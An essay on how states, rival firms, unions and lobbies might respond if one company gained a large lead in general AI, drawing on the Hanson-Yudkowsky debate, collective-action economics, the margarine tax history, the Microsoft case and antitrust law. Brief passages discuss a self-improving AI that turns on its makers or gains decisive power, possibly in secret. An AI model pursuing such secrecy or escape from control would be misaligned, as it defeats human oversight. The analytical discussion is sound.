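# How governments and lobbies might respond to one company's lead in general AI: bans, forced disclosure and the alternatives

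## The question: what happens if one company gets far ahead in general AI

General AI (AGI) means an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people. A few companies, called frontier developers, train the most capable AI models, and public comparisons currently place them months apart. A much larger gap would worry many people, because the leader could undersell almost anyone who sells mental work, and a government might depend on one private firm for research, defense or tax revenue. People often imagine that a government would respond by outlawing the technology or forcing the company to hand over its code. Other options include antitrust suits, permit requirements and taking over the company.

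### The UberTool case

The economist Robin Hanson described such a company in a November 2008 blog post, "Fund UberTool?". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the post and the long argument that followed between Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects a self-improving AI to be very hard to control.

Hanson starts with ordinary tools, and says that one type "aids" another if people use it to improve the other. Sometimes the aid runs in a circle, as when A helps improve B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A. When the circle is short and the help is strong, the whole set of tools improves quickly. These bursts usually run out, and by Hanson's count no more than three in human history did much to change how fast the world economy grows.

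Hanson imagines a venture capitalist who receives a business plan from UberTool Corp. The company has picked a set of tools that it thinks can improve one another, and it plans to spend millions on repeated rounds of improvement. It may sell some minor patents, but it would keep the main improvements for its own tool developers, who would use them in the next round. It would work in private and reveal itself only when its costs were low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asks what it would take to convince the investor that the plan has even a tiny chance.

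An AI developer fits the post's description once its models do much of the work of building better models and it keeps the best ones for its own staff, though the post never mentions AI.

Hanson doubted that such plans work, and his test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart wanted to build tools that would help his team build better tools, and he saw earlier than almost anyone what those tools would look like. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson argued that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users rather than one group. This is only one case, though, and Engelbart's tools could not invent anything themselves.

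A few days after the UberTool post, Hanson published "Friendliness Factors", a list of factors that affect how far the best competitor in a product race gets ahead of the rest. Some widen the gap, such as earlier wins that help a firm win again, or a design whose quality depends on a few crucial choices. Others narrow it, such as leaked information, shared standards, and firms needing inputs from each other. "Anti-Trust" also narrows it, because "Social coordination may prevent too much winning by a few." The list also includes legal barriers that stop competitors from sharing information and standards, so the law can also widen the gap.

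Yudkowsky replied with other factors. The one he cared about most was how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He then listed factors that other people tend to focus on, starting with "trust-busting", in which the competitors together, or some force outside the race, try to cap a firm's power or market share, or to "outlaw certain structures". Under this he included how well anyone can monitor the competitors and how well and how fast anyone can enforce the limits. Hanson then added many of these suggestions to his own list, so its antitrust entry may have come from Yudkowsky. Both men saw political limits on a winner as one force among many, but neither weighted the factors, so the lists don't show how strong a force it is.

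### How likely is a single winner?

Hanson gave less than a 1% chance that one AI system would "suddenly and without warning" go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he read Yudkowsky as giving it more than 10%. He argued from economic history. Humans took nearly everything when they displaced other apes, but the gains from farming and industry spread more widely because other people could copy the first movers. Hanson expected information to leak even more freely in future.

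Yudkowsky thought the rise of humans was the better comparison. He thought a mind that can redesign itself would gain so much from each improvement that others could not keep up by copying it. He described three ways the technology might turn out. If progress is smooth, no firm takes everything, even when firms keep their secrets. If it is somewhat steep, a firm that shares nothing will pull ahead as its gains compound, while sharing would limit it to a small part of the total. If there are cliffs, the firm that makes the next discovery can take over regardless of what everyone shared beforehand. He thought AI belonged in this last case. Forced disclosure could therefore decide who wins only if progress is somewhat steep.

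Others hold views between these two. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik expects many sectors of society to change together as AI gradually improves, but he does not rule out one project getting far ahead.

Hanson's 1% estimate applies only to a jump within weeks, from almost nothing, by a project that nobody was watching. A rich and famous company getting two years ahead by steady work is a different event, and it could be much more likely. The debate touched on this case only briefly. Yudkowsky wrote that his argument would still hold if the takeoff lasted two years. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a secret for two years "may be difficult but is hardly unheard-of".

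A technical lead also takes time to become market power. In a 2011 debate, Yudkowsky cited Carl Shulman's argument that whoever sold digital workers that ran 10% faster would soon control the whole market. He then conceded that it didn't hold for real markets. He recalled a study, which he thought was by McKinsey, in which factories differed fivefold in productivity and the weaker ones took ten years to shut down.

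### What the company would hold

The source code (the human-readable program) is only one of several parts of a large AI model, and often not the most valuable. A demand to "hand over the code" fits ordinary software better, where a competent rival needs only the source code to rebuild the product.

Language models still require a lot of code to define the model's structure, prepare the data, spread the training across thousands of chips and deliver answers to users. The part that defines the structure can be as short as a few hundred lines, and Google researchers published the basic design behind today's language models in 2017. The rest is longer and includes many techniques for saving time and money.

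Most of a model's abilities come from its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The weights start as random values. The training program takes a piece of text, measures how much probability the model gave to the word that came next, and adjusts the weights to make that word slightly more likely. It repeats this over trillions of words, and later stages reward good answers and finished tasks in a similar way. No one can tell everything a model will do by inspecting its weights, but they are easy to copy, since a trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a single drive.

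The training data includes text, images, programs, and practice problems with checkable answers. Computing power means chips, buildings and electricity, which the company needs both to train the model and to run it. A firm in UberTool's position would use much of its computing power to run copies of its own best model as researchers. The staff know which experiments failed and why, and have probably written down only part of this.

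A rival that receives only the source code still has to gather the data, find the chips and pay for months of training. A rival that receives the weights and has the chips might have the model working within days and could adapt it to new uses, but it would struggle to build the successor. Meanwhile, the leader's staff and computers keep working on newer models, so the copy becomes increasingly outdated.

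How much a rival gains from code alone depends on how much of intelligence is architecture, meaning the basic design of a mind, and how much is content, the mass of particular things a mind has learned. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this at length. Yudkowsky held that intelligence is mostly architecture and that a few deep insights might be enough, in which case a short document could give away nearly the whole lead. Hanson held that the power of future AI would come mainly from content and computing resources. Today's models look closer to Hanson's picture in where their ability is stored, since the weights are far larger than the code. But they look closer to Yudkowsky's in how they acquired their content, since a fairly simple learning method produced the weights. Hanson had admired a different approach, Cyc, a project to give a computer a large store of knowledge.

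### The argument under test

The claim that a large lead would end in a ban or in forced disclosure rests on five premises:

1. One company gains a large lead, and others notice.
2. Those who lose by it organize.
3. The state acts.
4. It acts by prohibition or forced disclosure and not by some other means.
5. It acts before the lead is beyond reach.

The chance of the whole chain is the product of the chances of each step, given the steps before it. If each of the five steps were 70% likely, the whole chain would be about 17% likely. At 90% a step, it would be about 59% likely. These figures are illustrations, not estimates, but they show how a story can sound plausible at every step and still be unlikely.

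A lead can be hard to notice. It is the time the next-best developer would need to match the leader's best system, whether or not the leader has released that system, and UberTool's plan is to release very little. Hanson argued in 2011 that firms try to keep secrets and fail, and that some knowingly accept leaks, for example by locating in Silicon Valley, because they also learn from their neighbors' leaks. Yudkowsky answered that a firm willing to spend more can keep its secrets, and cited the US National Security Agency as an example.

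The state might also act without waiting for anyone to organize. Shulman, in a comment that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted, doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave a private firm in charge of the first brain emulations, working computer copies of human brains. He thought the president would nationalize the firm. Hanson found this overwrought. He saw emulations as one more way to cut costs, which firms and nations would adopt because it was profitable. Neither had a precedent for such a firm, and emulations are not language models. In Shulman's scenario, the state acts quickly and forcefully, but it takes over the firm instead of banning its technology or forcing it to disclose it.

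A bigger lead gives rivals more reason to organize and officials more reason to listen, but it also leaves them less time to act. A lead is beyond reach once the state cannot enforce any order that would stop the company or let others catch up. In the UberTool case, the first unmistakable sign of the lead is the company's entry into one industry after another, and by then the lead may already be beyond reach.

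### Five kinds of response

| Response | What the state does | Who may use the system afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust action | It enforces competition law against the company's conduct, its mergers or its structure. | The company or its successors, and sometimes rivals |
| Forced disclosure | It makes the company reveal code, weights, data or technical documents to a regulator, to rivals or to the public. | The company, plus any recipient who gets enough of the parts and may use them |
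| Prohibition | It makes building or running certain systems illegal. | Nobody, within the scope of the ban |
| Permits | It requires government permission before a company trains or releases a model. | Whoever holds a permit |
| State control | It takes a stake in the company, directs its work or takes ownership. | The state, and those it lets in |

In an antitrust case, a court or regulator usually has to find that a dominant firm broke the law before it can order a remedy. Bans and permit rules apply in advance, even to companies that have done nothing wrong. In practice, these categories overlap. A court can order disclosure as a remedy, or impose a compulsory license, which obliges the company to let others use its technology for a set fee or for free. A permit that no applicant can obtain works as a ban. A ban meant to last until some condition is met is a moratorium, and it may become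 a permit system once the condition is met. State control ranges from a minority shareholding to nationalization, in which the state takes ownership or command of the company or its technology.

### Fear of power and fear of danger

People who want the state to step in may fear different things. In December 2008, Hanson distinguished two worries. The first is about the project, because the winners of the race may treat the losers badly. The second is that the product itself may turn on the people who made it. Yudkowsky immediately said the product was his main concern. UberTool raises only the first worry, since its tools do just what their owner wants.

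Hanson mostly suggested that companies address the problem of power themselves, by merging their projects, sharing information or buying shares in each other, so that a win for one would pay the rest. He saw some case for wider regulation of dangerous products, because a developer would bear only part of the loss from a very destructive failure. He wanted developers to show, perhaps through insurance, that they could pay for the harm they might do. He said that if most of the world shared Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger, governments would probably regulate AI development as severely as they do nuclear weapons. In 2011 Yudkowsky leaned toward more secrecy, which would favor concentrated projects, and he felt slightly better about the outcome that way.

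So the two fears can call for opposite measures. Someone who fears the company's power wants more people to have the technology, and publishing the weights would help a lot. For someone who fears the technology itself, publication may be the worst option, because it also equips careless and hostile users. Disclosure only to a regulator might help inspectors find dangers but would not help rivals catch up. A ban on training new models could slow the danger but still let the leader use the best existing model, unless the ban also covered use. Permits may screen out reckless developers, and may also protect the leading firm by making it more expensive to enter the market. Nationalization ends a private company's control of the technology but gives that control to a government, which already has an army and a police force.

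The measures also differ in whether a government can reverse them. It can repeal a ban, withdraw a permit or sell a company back to investors, but it cannot recall model weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

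## Who would lobby against the leader, and what each group would ask for

A company far ahead in general AI would make enemies in many industries. But someone has to pay for the lawyers, lobbyists and campaigns needed to persuade a government to act, and most of those who would gain from a law against the leader would rather let others pay.

### Why a few big losers lobby harder than many small ones

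When a group wins a favorable law, even members who did nothing to get it passed benefit. In a large group, one member's contribution also makes little difference, and each member's share is small if the gain has to be divided. The economist Mancur Olson made this problem famous in 1965. *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (Esteban and Ray, 2001) quotes an older example from the economist Vilfredo Pareto. If a measure takes one franc from each of a thousand people and gives the thousand francs to one man, he will work hard for it and they will hardly resist.

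An example with invented numbers shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose the leader's success will cost other firms $3 billion in total, and a proposed law would prevent the whole loss. The leader spends $10 million fighting the law. The other firms' chance of winning equals their share of total spending by both sides, so if they spend X million dollars, their chance is X/(X + 10).

Each firm keeps spending as long as another dollar raises its expected gain by more than a dollar. For a firm that stands to lose S million dollars, another dollar adds 10S/(X + 10)² dollars, so the firm stops when X + 10 = √(10S).

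- **Three firms lose $1 billion each.** They stop when X reaches 90. They spend $90 million in total, or $30 million each if they split it evenly, and have a 90% chance of winning.
- **Three thousand firms lose $1 million each.** Even the first dollar returns only ten cents to the firm that spends it. Nobody spends anything, and the law fails.

If the members of either group acted together, they would spend about $163 million in total, so even the three large firms spend less than would be best for them as a group. If one of the three stood to lose $2 billion and the other two $500 million each, that firm would spend about $131 million and the other two would spend nothing.

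In this example, a firm starts to spend on lobbying only when its own loss exceeds $10 million. A company like UberTool could cause losses that large at thousands of firms. But the leader would also spend more once others lobbied against it, and it might have more to lose than anyone.

Esteban and Ray showed that Olson's result depends on how quickly extra effort becomes harder to make. The example assumes that a firm can spare its last dollar as easily as its first, which is roughly true of a rich company that can easily borrow. But each extra hour of campaigning is harder to spare than the last. Suppose the burden of one more unit of effort rises in proportion to the effort already made. Each of the 3,000 firms has a thousandth of a large firm's stake, but it also needs to make only a thousandth of the effort, and at that level one more unit is a thousandth as burdensome. The two groups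 then make the same total effort. If the burden rises faster than this, or if members don't have to divide the prize, the group with more members does better.

The leader's few AI rivals would therefore probably hire lobbyists, while displaced workers would do better with votes, strikes and marches. Olson also argued that large groups can lobby through organizations that people join for other reasons. Unions, for example, bargain over wages, and medical associations publish journals and help members with malpractice suits. These organizations already exist, so they could lobby even if there is little time to act.

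### Losing money and losing power

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, argued that the people who block a technology are those who have political power and expect the technology to take it away. They doubted that people who would only lose money would stop it. The Luddites, skilled weavers whom machines had put out of work, failed to stop the machines. A group strong enough to block a technology could usually let it in and tax it instead, which might pay better.

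Their model has a ruler who also owns the old industry. If the ruler blocks the new technology, the ruler keeps the old profits P, pays a cost C for blocking, and stays in power with probability q. If the ruler allows it, the old profits disappear, and the ruler stays in power with a lower or equal probability s. Power is worth T in general taxes, plus R in taxes on the new industry if there is one. Blocking is worth qT + P − C, and allowing is worth s(T + R), so the ruler blocks if

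(q − s)T + P − sR > C.

With invented values of T = 100, P = 20, R = 50 and C = 10, the left side is −30 if the ruler is sure to stay in power either way, so the ruler allows the technology and taxes it. If blocking gives a 90% chance of staying in power and allowing gives only 50%, the left side is 35, and the ruler blocks the technology.

Acemoglu and Robinson used this idea to explain the spread of railways. In 1850 Britain had 9,797 km of track and Germany 5,856 km, but the Habsburg Empire had only 1,357 km and the Russian Empire 501 km. Landowners stood to lose money from industry in all four places. In Britain and Germany they expected to keep their political power, and they did not block industry. In the Russian and Habsburg Empires the rulers feared that railways would bring revolution. The two economists called their reasons for the difference speculative, and four cases are too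 few to settle the matter.

*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2002) argues that elites rarely block development when political competition is strong or their position is very secure. They are more likely to block it when they face little competition but still fear being replaced. A foreign threat also makes blocking less attractive. Russia's elites, for example, stopped blocking development after the country lost the Crimean War.

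On this theory, a ban is unlikely in the United States because it has competitive elections and a strong foreign rival in AI. This could change if officials came to fear the company itself, but they might then prefer to take it over, which would remove the threat and keep the revenue.

### Using rules against rivals

A firm can also ask the state to hold back a competitor without stopping the technology altogether. Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, listed four things industries seek from governments: money, control over who may enter the market, rules that affect substitutes and complements, and help with fixing prices. He thought an industry would usually prefer entry controls to money, because new firms would enter and share the money. As an example of an industry opposing a substitute, he said butter producers want to suppress margarine.

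Another of Stigler's examples was the fight between railroads and trucks, which had become serious competitors by the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck's load to 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. He found that weight limits were stricter in states where railroad hauls were short, because trucks competed best on short hauls.

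Stigler claimed that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and benefits from it. In a review of his article, Carrigan and Coglianese say that this exaggerates the power of business. Industries often fail to stop costly rules, and in the late 1970s and early 1980s the United States removed many of the entry barriers that Stigler had described. The truck evidence could also be explained without industry influence, since states with long railroad hauls may have fewer people for heavy trucks to endanger.

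Carrigan and Coglianese also describe the economist Sam Peltzman's extension of the theory, in which officials look for the mix of favors that wins the most support overall, so no group gets everything it wants. This suggests that an industry that asks for a ban will often have to settle for a tax or a permit requirement.

### What each group would want

| Group | What it would ask for | How easily it could organize |
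|---|---|---|
| AI rivals | Access to the leader's technology, or disclosure of it | Easily, since they are few and each has a lot to lose |
| Displaced industries and workers | Prohibition in their own field, taxes or delay | Mostly through existing associations and unions |
| Business customers | Reliable access at fair prices | Easily for large firms, rarely for small ones |
| Safety campaigners | A halt to more powerful systems | Through donors and volunteers who act from conviction |
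| The leader | Rules that it can meet and others cannot | It can act alone |

Rival AI companies want to sell AI, so a general ban would hurt them too. They would gain far more from getting the leader's weights or the right to build on its models. Sharing the leader's technology this way would not help an accounting firm that is losing clients to AI, because five companies selling cheap AI accountants would hurt it as much as one, and competition might lower prices further. The firm would prefer a rule that only a licensed human may sign accounts, or a tax on accounting done by AI.

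Customers would like the AI to stay cheap and available. The Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly group, proposed many measures that would help them in its *Submission to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025), sent to the White House. It asked the government to regulate cloud computing, which most AI companies rent from a few large firms, as a public utility with fair prices and equal access. It also proposed making different companies' models work together, forcing some dominant firms to sell parts of their business, and spending public money on computing power and open-source AI. It did not ask for a ban on advanced AI.

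Safety campaigners fear the technology itself, so they would oppose spreading it more widely. They could join the displaced industries in calling for a ban, which would give customers and AI rivals a reason to defend the leader. Two coalitions could then form, one seeking access to the technology and the other seeking a ban, and each would oppose the other's bill.

The leader could also make a separate deal with one of these groups. It could offer customers long contracts at low prices, license its technology to the most troublesome rival, or accept a safety rule that it already meets. A large lead would give it plenty of money for this.

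### The dairy lobby against margarine

American dairy farmers tried to get a cheaper substitute for butter banned in the 1880s. A French chemist had invented oleomargarine, an artificial butter, in the late 1860s, and American factories began making it a few years later. According to the Georgia Public Policy Foundation's *The Bitter Battle Over Bogus Butter*, dairymen formed a National Association for the Prevention of Adulteration of Butter in 1882. By the middle of the decade, 17 states regulated margarine's packaging and labels, and seven had banned its manufacture and sale.

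Minnesota banned margarine in 1885, and two years later its governor announced that sales had virtually stopped (Minnesota Historical Society, *Minnesota's Margarine Battles, 1885–1975*). But state laws could not end the trade in the rest of the country, so the dairy industry turned to Congress. It complained that sellers might pass margarine off as butter and that butter might lose market share, according to *Oleomargarine Act of 1886*, by the US government's firearms and alcohol agency. The first complaint concerned a real fraud, which gave the campaign a public purpose.

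Some supporters of the bill in Congress wanted much more than honest labels. One wished to "utterly destroy the manufacture of all counterfeit butter and cheese", according to the Encyclopedia Dubuque, a local history site. An opponent mocked the bill with an amendment to tax chicken incubators to protect "the great American hen". Meatpackers also opposed the dairy lobby, according to the farm news site AGDAILY. They had reason to, because early margarine was made largely from beef fat.

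The federal law of August 1886 taxed margarine instead of banning it, and in doing so Congress accepted that people could legally make it. The tax was two cents a pound, and annual permits cost $600 for manufacturers, $480 for wholesalers and $48 for retailers. The tax authorities hired a chemist and a microscopist to help enforce the law. Penalties included fines for dealers who knowingly bought unstamped margarine to sell, according to the National Archives' *I Can't Believe It's Not Oleomargarine* (2015).

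The dairy lobby kept pushing for restrictions on margarine. In 1901 the Senate Committee on Agriculture and Forestry, in *Oleomargarine and Other Imitation Dairy Products, Etc*, recommended a higher tax on margarine colored to look like butter and recommended making margarine subject to the laws of any state it entered. The next year, Congress raised the tax on colored margarine to ten cents a pound.

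The coalition broke up when margarine manufacturers began to use more American crops, especially soybeans. The Midwest produced both soybeans and milk, so its members of Congress no longer agreed about margarine, and Congress repealed the federal taxes on it in 1950, according to a history by the U.S. House of Representatives. Wisconsin kept its own restrictions until 1967.

This history partly supports the prediction of a ban. Displaced producers organized, asked for prohibition and got it in several states. At the federal level they got taxes and permits, which lasted more than 60 years but never closed the industry. The history also counts against a simple reading of Olson, because dairy farmers were a very large group. They had votes in many states and a common interest that they didn't have to divide.

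An AI company would have allies, as margarine makers had in meatpackers and soybean farmers. Chipmakers, power companies, builders and investors all earn money from its growth, so it would be harder to isolate than a margarine factory. A state ban would also be less effective, because customers can reach the company's service over the internet. The dairy lobby's national association was founded four years before the federal margarine law passed. Opponents of an AI company might have less time to organize, because its AI could improve itself in the meantime.

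### Microsoft's rivals

The campaign against Microsoft in the 1990s fits Olson's theory better. A few companies had a great deal to lose and paid for most of the lobbying. Netscape sold a web browser, and Microsoft had begun giving its own away with Windows. In 1996 Netscape's lawyers, including Gary Reback, urged the US Justice Department to act. In 1998 Netscape, Sun Microsystems, Oracle and others backed a lobbying group called ProComp, which brought in the former senator Bob Dole and the former judge Robert Bork. Bork was a useful ally because he had spent much of his career arguing for less antitrust enforcement.

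These companies sold products that ran on Windows or competed with parts of it, so they wanted Microsoft to stop tying its products together and to give rivals' products a fair chance to connect with its own. None of them asked the government to outlaw Windows. The federal government and 20 states sued Microsoft in May 1998, and the case eventually forced it to share some technical information.

Rivals' lobbying helped produce the case against Microsoft, but the Justice Department had been investigating the company for years and had settled an earlier case with it in 1994. The rivals supplied documents, legal arguments and witnesses that officials would have struggled to gather themselves. Netscape's chief executive was the government's first witness at the trial.

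Netscape gained little from the result. The lawsuit came almost two years after its 1996 complaint, and by the end of 1998 it had agreed to sell itself to America Online. A company that is losing quickly may be sold or shut down before a remedy arrives, even if its case is heard.

Rival AI companies would probably make similar requests, including forced disclosure. They are few enough to coordinate easily, have expert staff who can explain the technology to officials, and have their own products to protect. Forced disclosure therefore has a stronger lobby behind it than one might expect for such an unfamiliar policy, though rivals would also accept something milder, such as a right to buy access to the leader's AI.

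### How a prepared leader might respond

The 2006 essay *Corporate Cornucopia* looked at these conflicts from the leader's side. It imagined a company that owns the first nanofactory, a hypothetical machine that builds products from molecules and could make cheap replacements for most manufactured goods. Like UberTool, the company could enter many industries at once. The essay assumed that competitors would need a few years to catch up.

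The paper predicted antitrust trouble whatever prices the company charged. High prices would look like monopoly, while low prices would take customers from established firms and look like an attempt to destroy them. The paper also warned that governments might force the company to share its technology, or might steal it. It described a general boycott as very unlikely because the products would be too useful for every major country to refuse.

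Much of the essay is advice on keeping opponents apart. The company could:

- share the technology legally with a few partners who agree not to spread it, so that the market looks competitive;
- borrow heavily, so that powerful creditors want it to survive;
- keep spending on research it has already finished, so that rivals think the technology is expensive to copy;
- play down what the technology can do, to calm the public and the government.

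The essay suggested breaking some regulations and using lawyers to delay the fines until they no longer mattered. It predicted that the public would be hostile anyway, and estimated that the technology would make 10% to 20% of American jobs obsolete within a year.

Nobody has built such a machine, so these are guesses about a company that is unusually rational and well prepared. Some of the advice is dishonest and would give prosecutors a case if it came out. But sharing with chosen partners is easy to imagine in AI, where large developers already sell access through cloud companies and take money from them. Sharing would turn some of the companies most likely to complain into allies.

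### The AI lobbies of 2025 and 2026

Political groups were campaigning over AI well before any company had a lead like UberTool's. In August 2025, supporters including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future with more than $100 million. This network of political action committees, which raise money to influence elections, favored light national rules over strict state ones. It soon announced a campaign against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress.

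Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, set up a rival network that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, gave $20 million to the network's advocacy group, Public First Action, in February 2026. So AI companies and their investors were funding much of both sides. None of this money was for outlawing AI, and it shows that the frontier developers don't all share one interest.

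Money doesn't always decide the outcome. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposal that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for ten years, although many technology companies supported it. Unions, child-safety groups, state officials and politicians from both parties had opposed it. These opponents only had to agree that states should keep their existing powers, whereas a ban would require them to agree on what to prohibit.

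The closest thing to such an agreement is a statement published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signers included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who served in the Obama and Biden administrations. Such broad support could matter in a closely divided Congress. But signing a statement takes almost no effort, and people who agree on superintelligence may still disagree about jobs, defense spending or the systems already on sale.

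Unions have mostly asked for protection in particular jobs. California's legislature twice passed bills, backed by the Teamsters union, that would have required a human driver in heavy self-driving trucks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both, in 2023 and 2024. Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts did better in their 2025 contract, which kept a ban on fully automated terminals. They could close the ports by striking, as they had for three days in October 2024. Office workers whom an AI could replace would have less leverage, because a strike would give their employers another reason to buy the AI.

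AI company staff are few, but they know things that officials and campaigners don't. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies supported a California safety bill in 2024, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a court to hear their objections to the company's plan to loosen its nonprofit's control. Staff could be especially important if the leader kept its best system secret, since they might be the only people able to tell the government about it.

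### AI chiefs who ask for oversight

Some heads of AI companies have asked governments to regulate their companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate committee in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models. Critics suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry steers its regulator for its own benefit. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing this strategy by spreading fear.

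Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that start-ups were among the company's most important customers, so it had no reason to harm them. He also pointed out that the California safety law his company had supported exempted firms with less than $500 million in annual revenue. OpenAI made a similar argument in 2023, saying that models below a high level of capability should not need permits or audits.

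These replies answer part of the charge, because a company that only wanted to keep newcomers out would not ask for rules that exempt them. Altman also later told senators, in May 2025, that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous", which fits poorly with a steady plan to use permits as protection from competitors. But he may have liked permits better when they were a distant idea than when they could delay his own products.

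The chiefs could also be sincere and still profit from the rules. Carrigan and Coglianese make this point about Stigler, who assumed that a rule that helps an industry must harm the public. A safety test could prevent a disaster and also cost the leader less than its rivals, because the leader already has the staff to run it. Exempting small firms would not remove this advantage, because the companies that might soon overtake the leader are the next two or three developers, which are too large to be exempt.

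## Whether monopoly law reaches a lead that was won fairly

Rivals of a leading AI company would probably try competition law early, because they could sue under existing law without waiting for a legislature. In the United States the main law against a single dominant company is section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which makes it illegal to monopolize a market or attempt to. But merely having a monopoly is legal, and so is most of what the UberTool company does.

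### The American test

The Supreme Court set out the two parts of the test in 1966, in a case against the alarm company Grinnell. A plaintiff has to prove that the company has monopoly power in a defined market, and that it gained or kept this power deliberately, not just through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". Grinnell lost on both. Its companies had 87% of the market for alarm services run from a central station, and they had built that share by buying competitors and agreeing with others to stay out of each other's territory.

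Monopoly power is the power to raise prices well above the competitive level or to shut competitors out. Courts usually infer it from market share, so their conclusion depends heavily on which products count as part of the market. Economists often imagine that one company sells every product in a proposed market, and ask whether it could profitably raise prices by about 5%. If too many customers would switch to other products, the market has to include those products too. In 1945 Judge Learned Hand wrote that a 90% share was enough for a monopoly, 60% or so was doubtful and 33% was certainly too little.

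Plaintiffs often lose on this part of the test. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, lost its case against Meta in November 2025 because the judge decided that TikTok and YouTube competed with Facebook and Instagram.

The second part of the test requires exclusionary conduct, which keeps rivals out by means other than a better or cheaper product. Examples include contracts that stop customers from buying elsewhere and selling below cost until a rival goes bankrupt. The company can reply that it had a legitimate business reason, and the plaintiff then has to show that the reason is false or that the harm outweighs it. A company that doesn't yet have a monopoly can break the law by trying to get one, but the plaintiff still has to prove exclusionary conduct.

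### Why companies rarely have to help their rivals

American companies can generally choose whom they do business with. The best-known exception is *Aspen Skiing*, a 1985 Supreme Court case. One company owned three of the four ski areas in Aspen, and a smaller competitor owned the fourth. For years they sold a joint ticket to all four. The larger company ended the joint ticket and wouldn't even sell its own lift tickets to the competitor at full retail price. The competitor's market share fell from about 20% to 11% in four years. The Court upheld a verdict against the larger company because it had turned away profitable sales and had no convincing reason except to hurt its competitor.

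In *Trinko* (2004) the Court refused to extend this exception. A telecommunications law required Verizon to share its local telephone network with competitors. A law firm that bought phone service from one of them, AT&T, said Verizon had deliberately filled the competitors' orders badly. The Court held that this didn't violate section 2. Verizon had never chosen to sell this kind of access, so its reluctance didn't suggest that it was giving up profits to harm anyone.

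The Court also gave general reasons against forcing companies to share. Companies may invest less if they have to share the results, judges are badly placed to set prices and terms, and rivals forced to negotiate may start to collude. The Court added that charging monopoly prices is lawful, because the hope of monopoly profits attracts people who take risks and innovate.

An AI company that has always kept its best model to itself is in a stronger legal position than Verizon was, because no law requires it to share the model.

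### Dominance in Europe

European Union law forbids companies from abusing a dominant position, and it reaches further than section 2. Courts presume that a company with half of a market is dominant, and unfairly high prices can count as abuse, although such cases are rare.

Under EU law, a dominant company must supply a rival if the rival can't compete without its product, a refusal would eliminate effective competition, and the company has no good reason to refuse. If the rival wants intellectual property, it usually also has to show that it would offer something new that customers want. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice eased this test in a case about Android Auto, Google's software for cars. It ruled that if a dominant company built a platform for others to use, refusing to connect a rival's app can be abuse even if the rival could survive without the platform.

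The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 doesn't require proof of dominance or abuse. It applies to "gatekeepers", companies that run certain large online platforms. The European Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it has:

- annual EU revenue of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion;
- at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.

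| | Sherman Act, section 2 | EU law on dominance | Digital Markets Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those that have a monopoly or are close to one | Dominant companies | Gatekeepers |
| What the authority has to prove | Exclusionary conduct | Abuse, which can include unfair prices | Breach of a listed duty |
| When a company must deal with rivals | Almost only when it ends profitable dealings to hurt one | When they can't compete without its product, and on some platforms built for others | When the act lists the duty, such as giving access to a phone's features |

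The Commission fined Apple and Meta a total of €700 million under this act in April 2025. Barnett (2026), in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy*, describes American, European and British regulators' investigations into the young AI market as a further step in the same campaign.

The EU's Digital Markets Act lists ten kinds of service, including search engines, virtual assistants and cloud computing, but not general AI models. Some European officials want to extend it to AI, according to *Antitrust at a Crossroads*, a paper from ACT, a technology trade group that opposes the extension.

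### UberTool in court

The UberTool company doesn't sell a model, so it has no share of sales for a court to measure. A plaintiff could ask the court to count the company's use of its own tools, citing Judge Hand's 90% figure for the aluminum company Alcoa, which included metal that Alcoa used in its own products. But the plaintiff would also have to show that UberTool had excluded someone, and UberTool hasn't cut anyone off, because it never sold its tools.

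The company then enters other industries. Suppose an hour of accounting work costs ordinary firms $100 to provide and costs UberTool $5. UberTool charges $60 and soon has 80% of the market. It now probably has monopoly power in accounting, but it gained that power by charging less. The ordinary firms could claim that it was pricing them out of business. Under a 1993 Supreme Court decision, they would have to prove that UberTool was charging less than its own costs and was likely to recover the losses later. They couldn't prove this, because its price is twelve times its cost. The same thing could happen in law, design and engineering without any violation of section 2.

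The accountants would have a slightly better chance under European law. They could argue that UberTool must license its model to them because no one can compete in accounting without it. But they would also need to show that they planned to offer a new product, and they probably couldn't, because they want to sell the same service. If UberTool later raised its price to $300, the Commission could investigate the price as unfair, which American authorities could not do. The Digital Markets Act wouldn't apply to UberTool, however large it became, because UberTool doesn't run a platform that connects other businesses with their customers.

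### Changes that would put the company at risk

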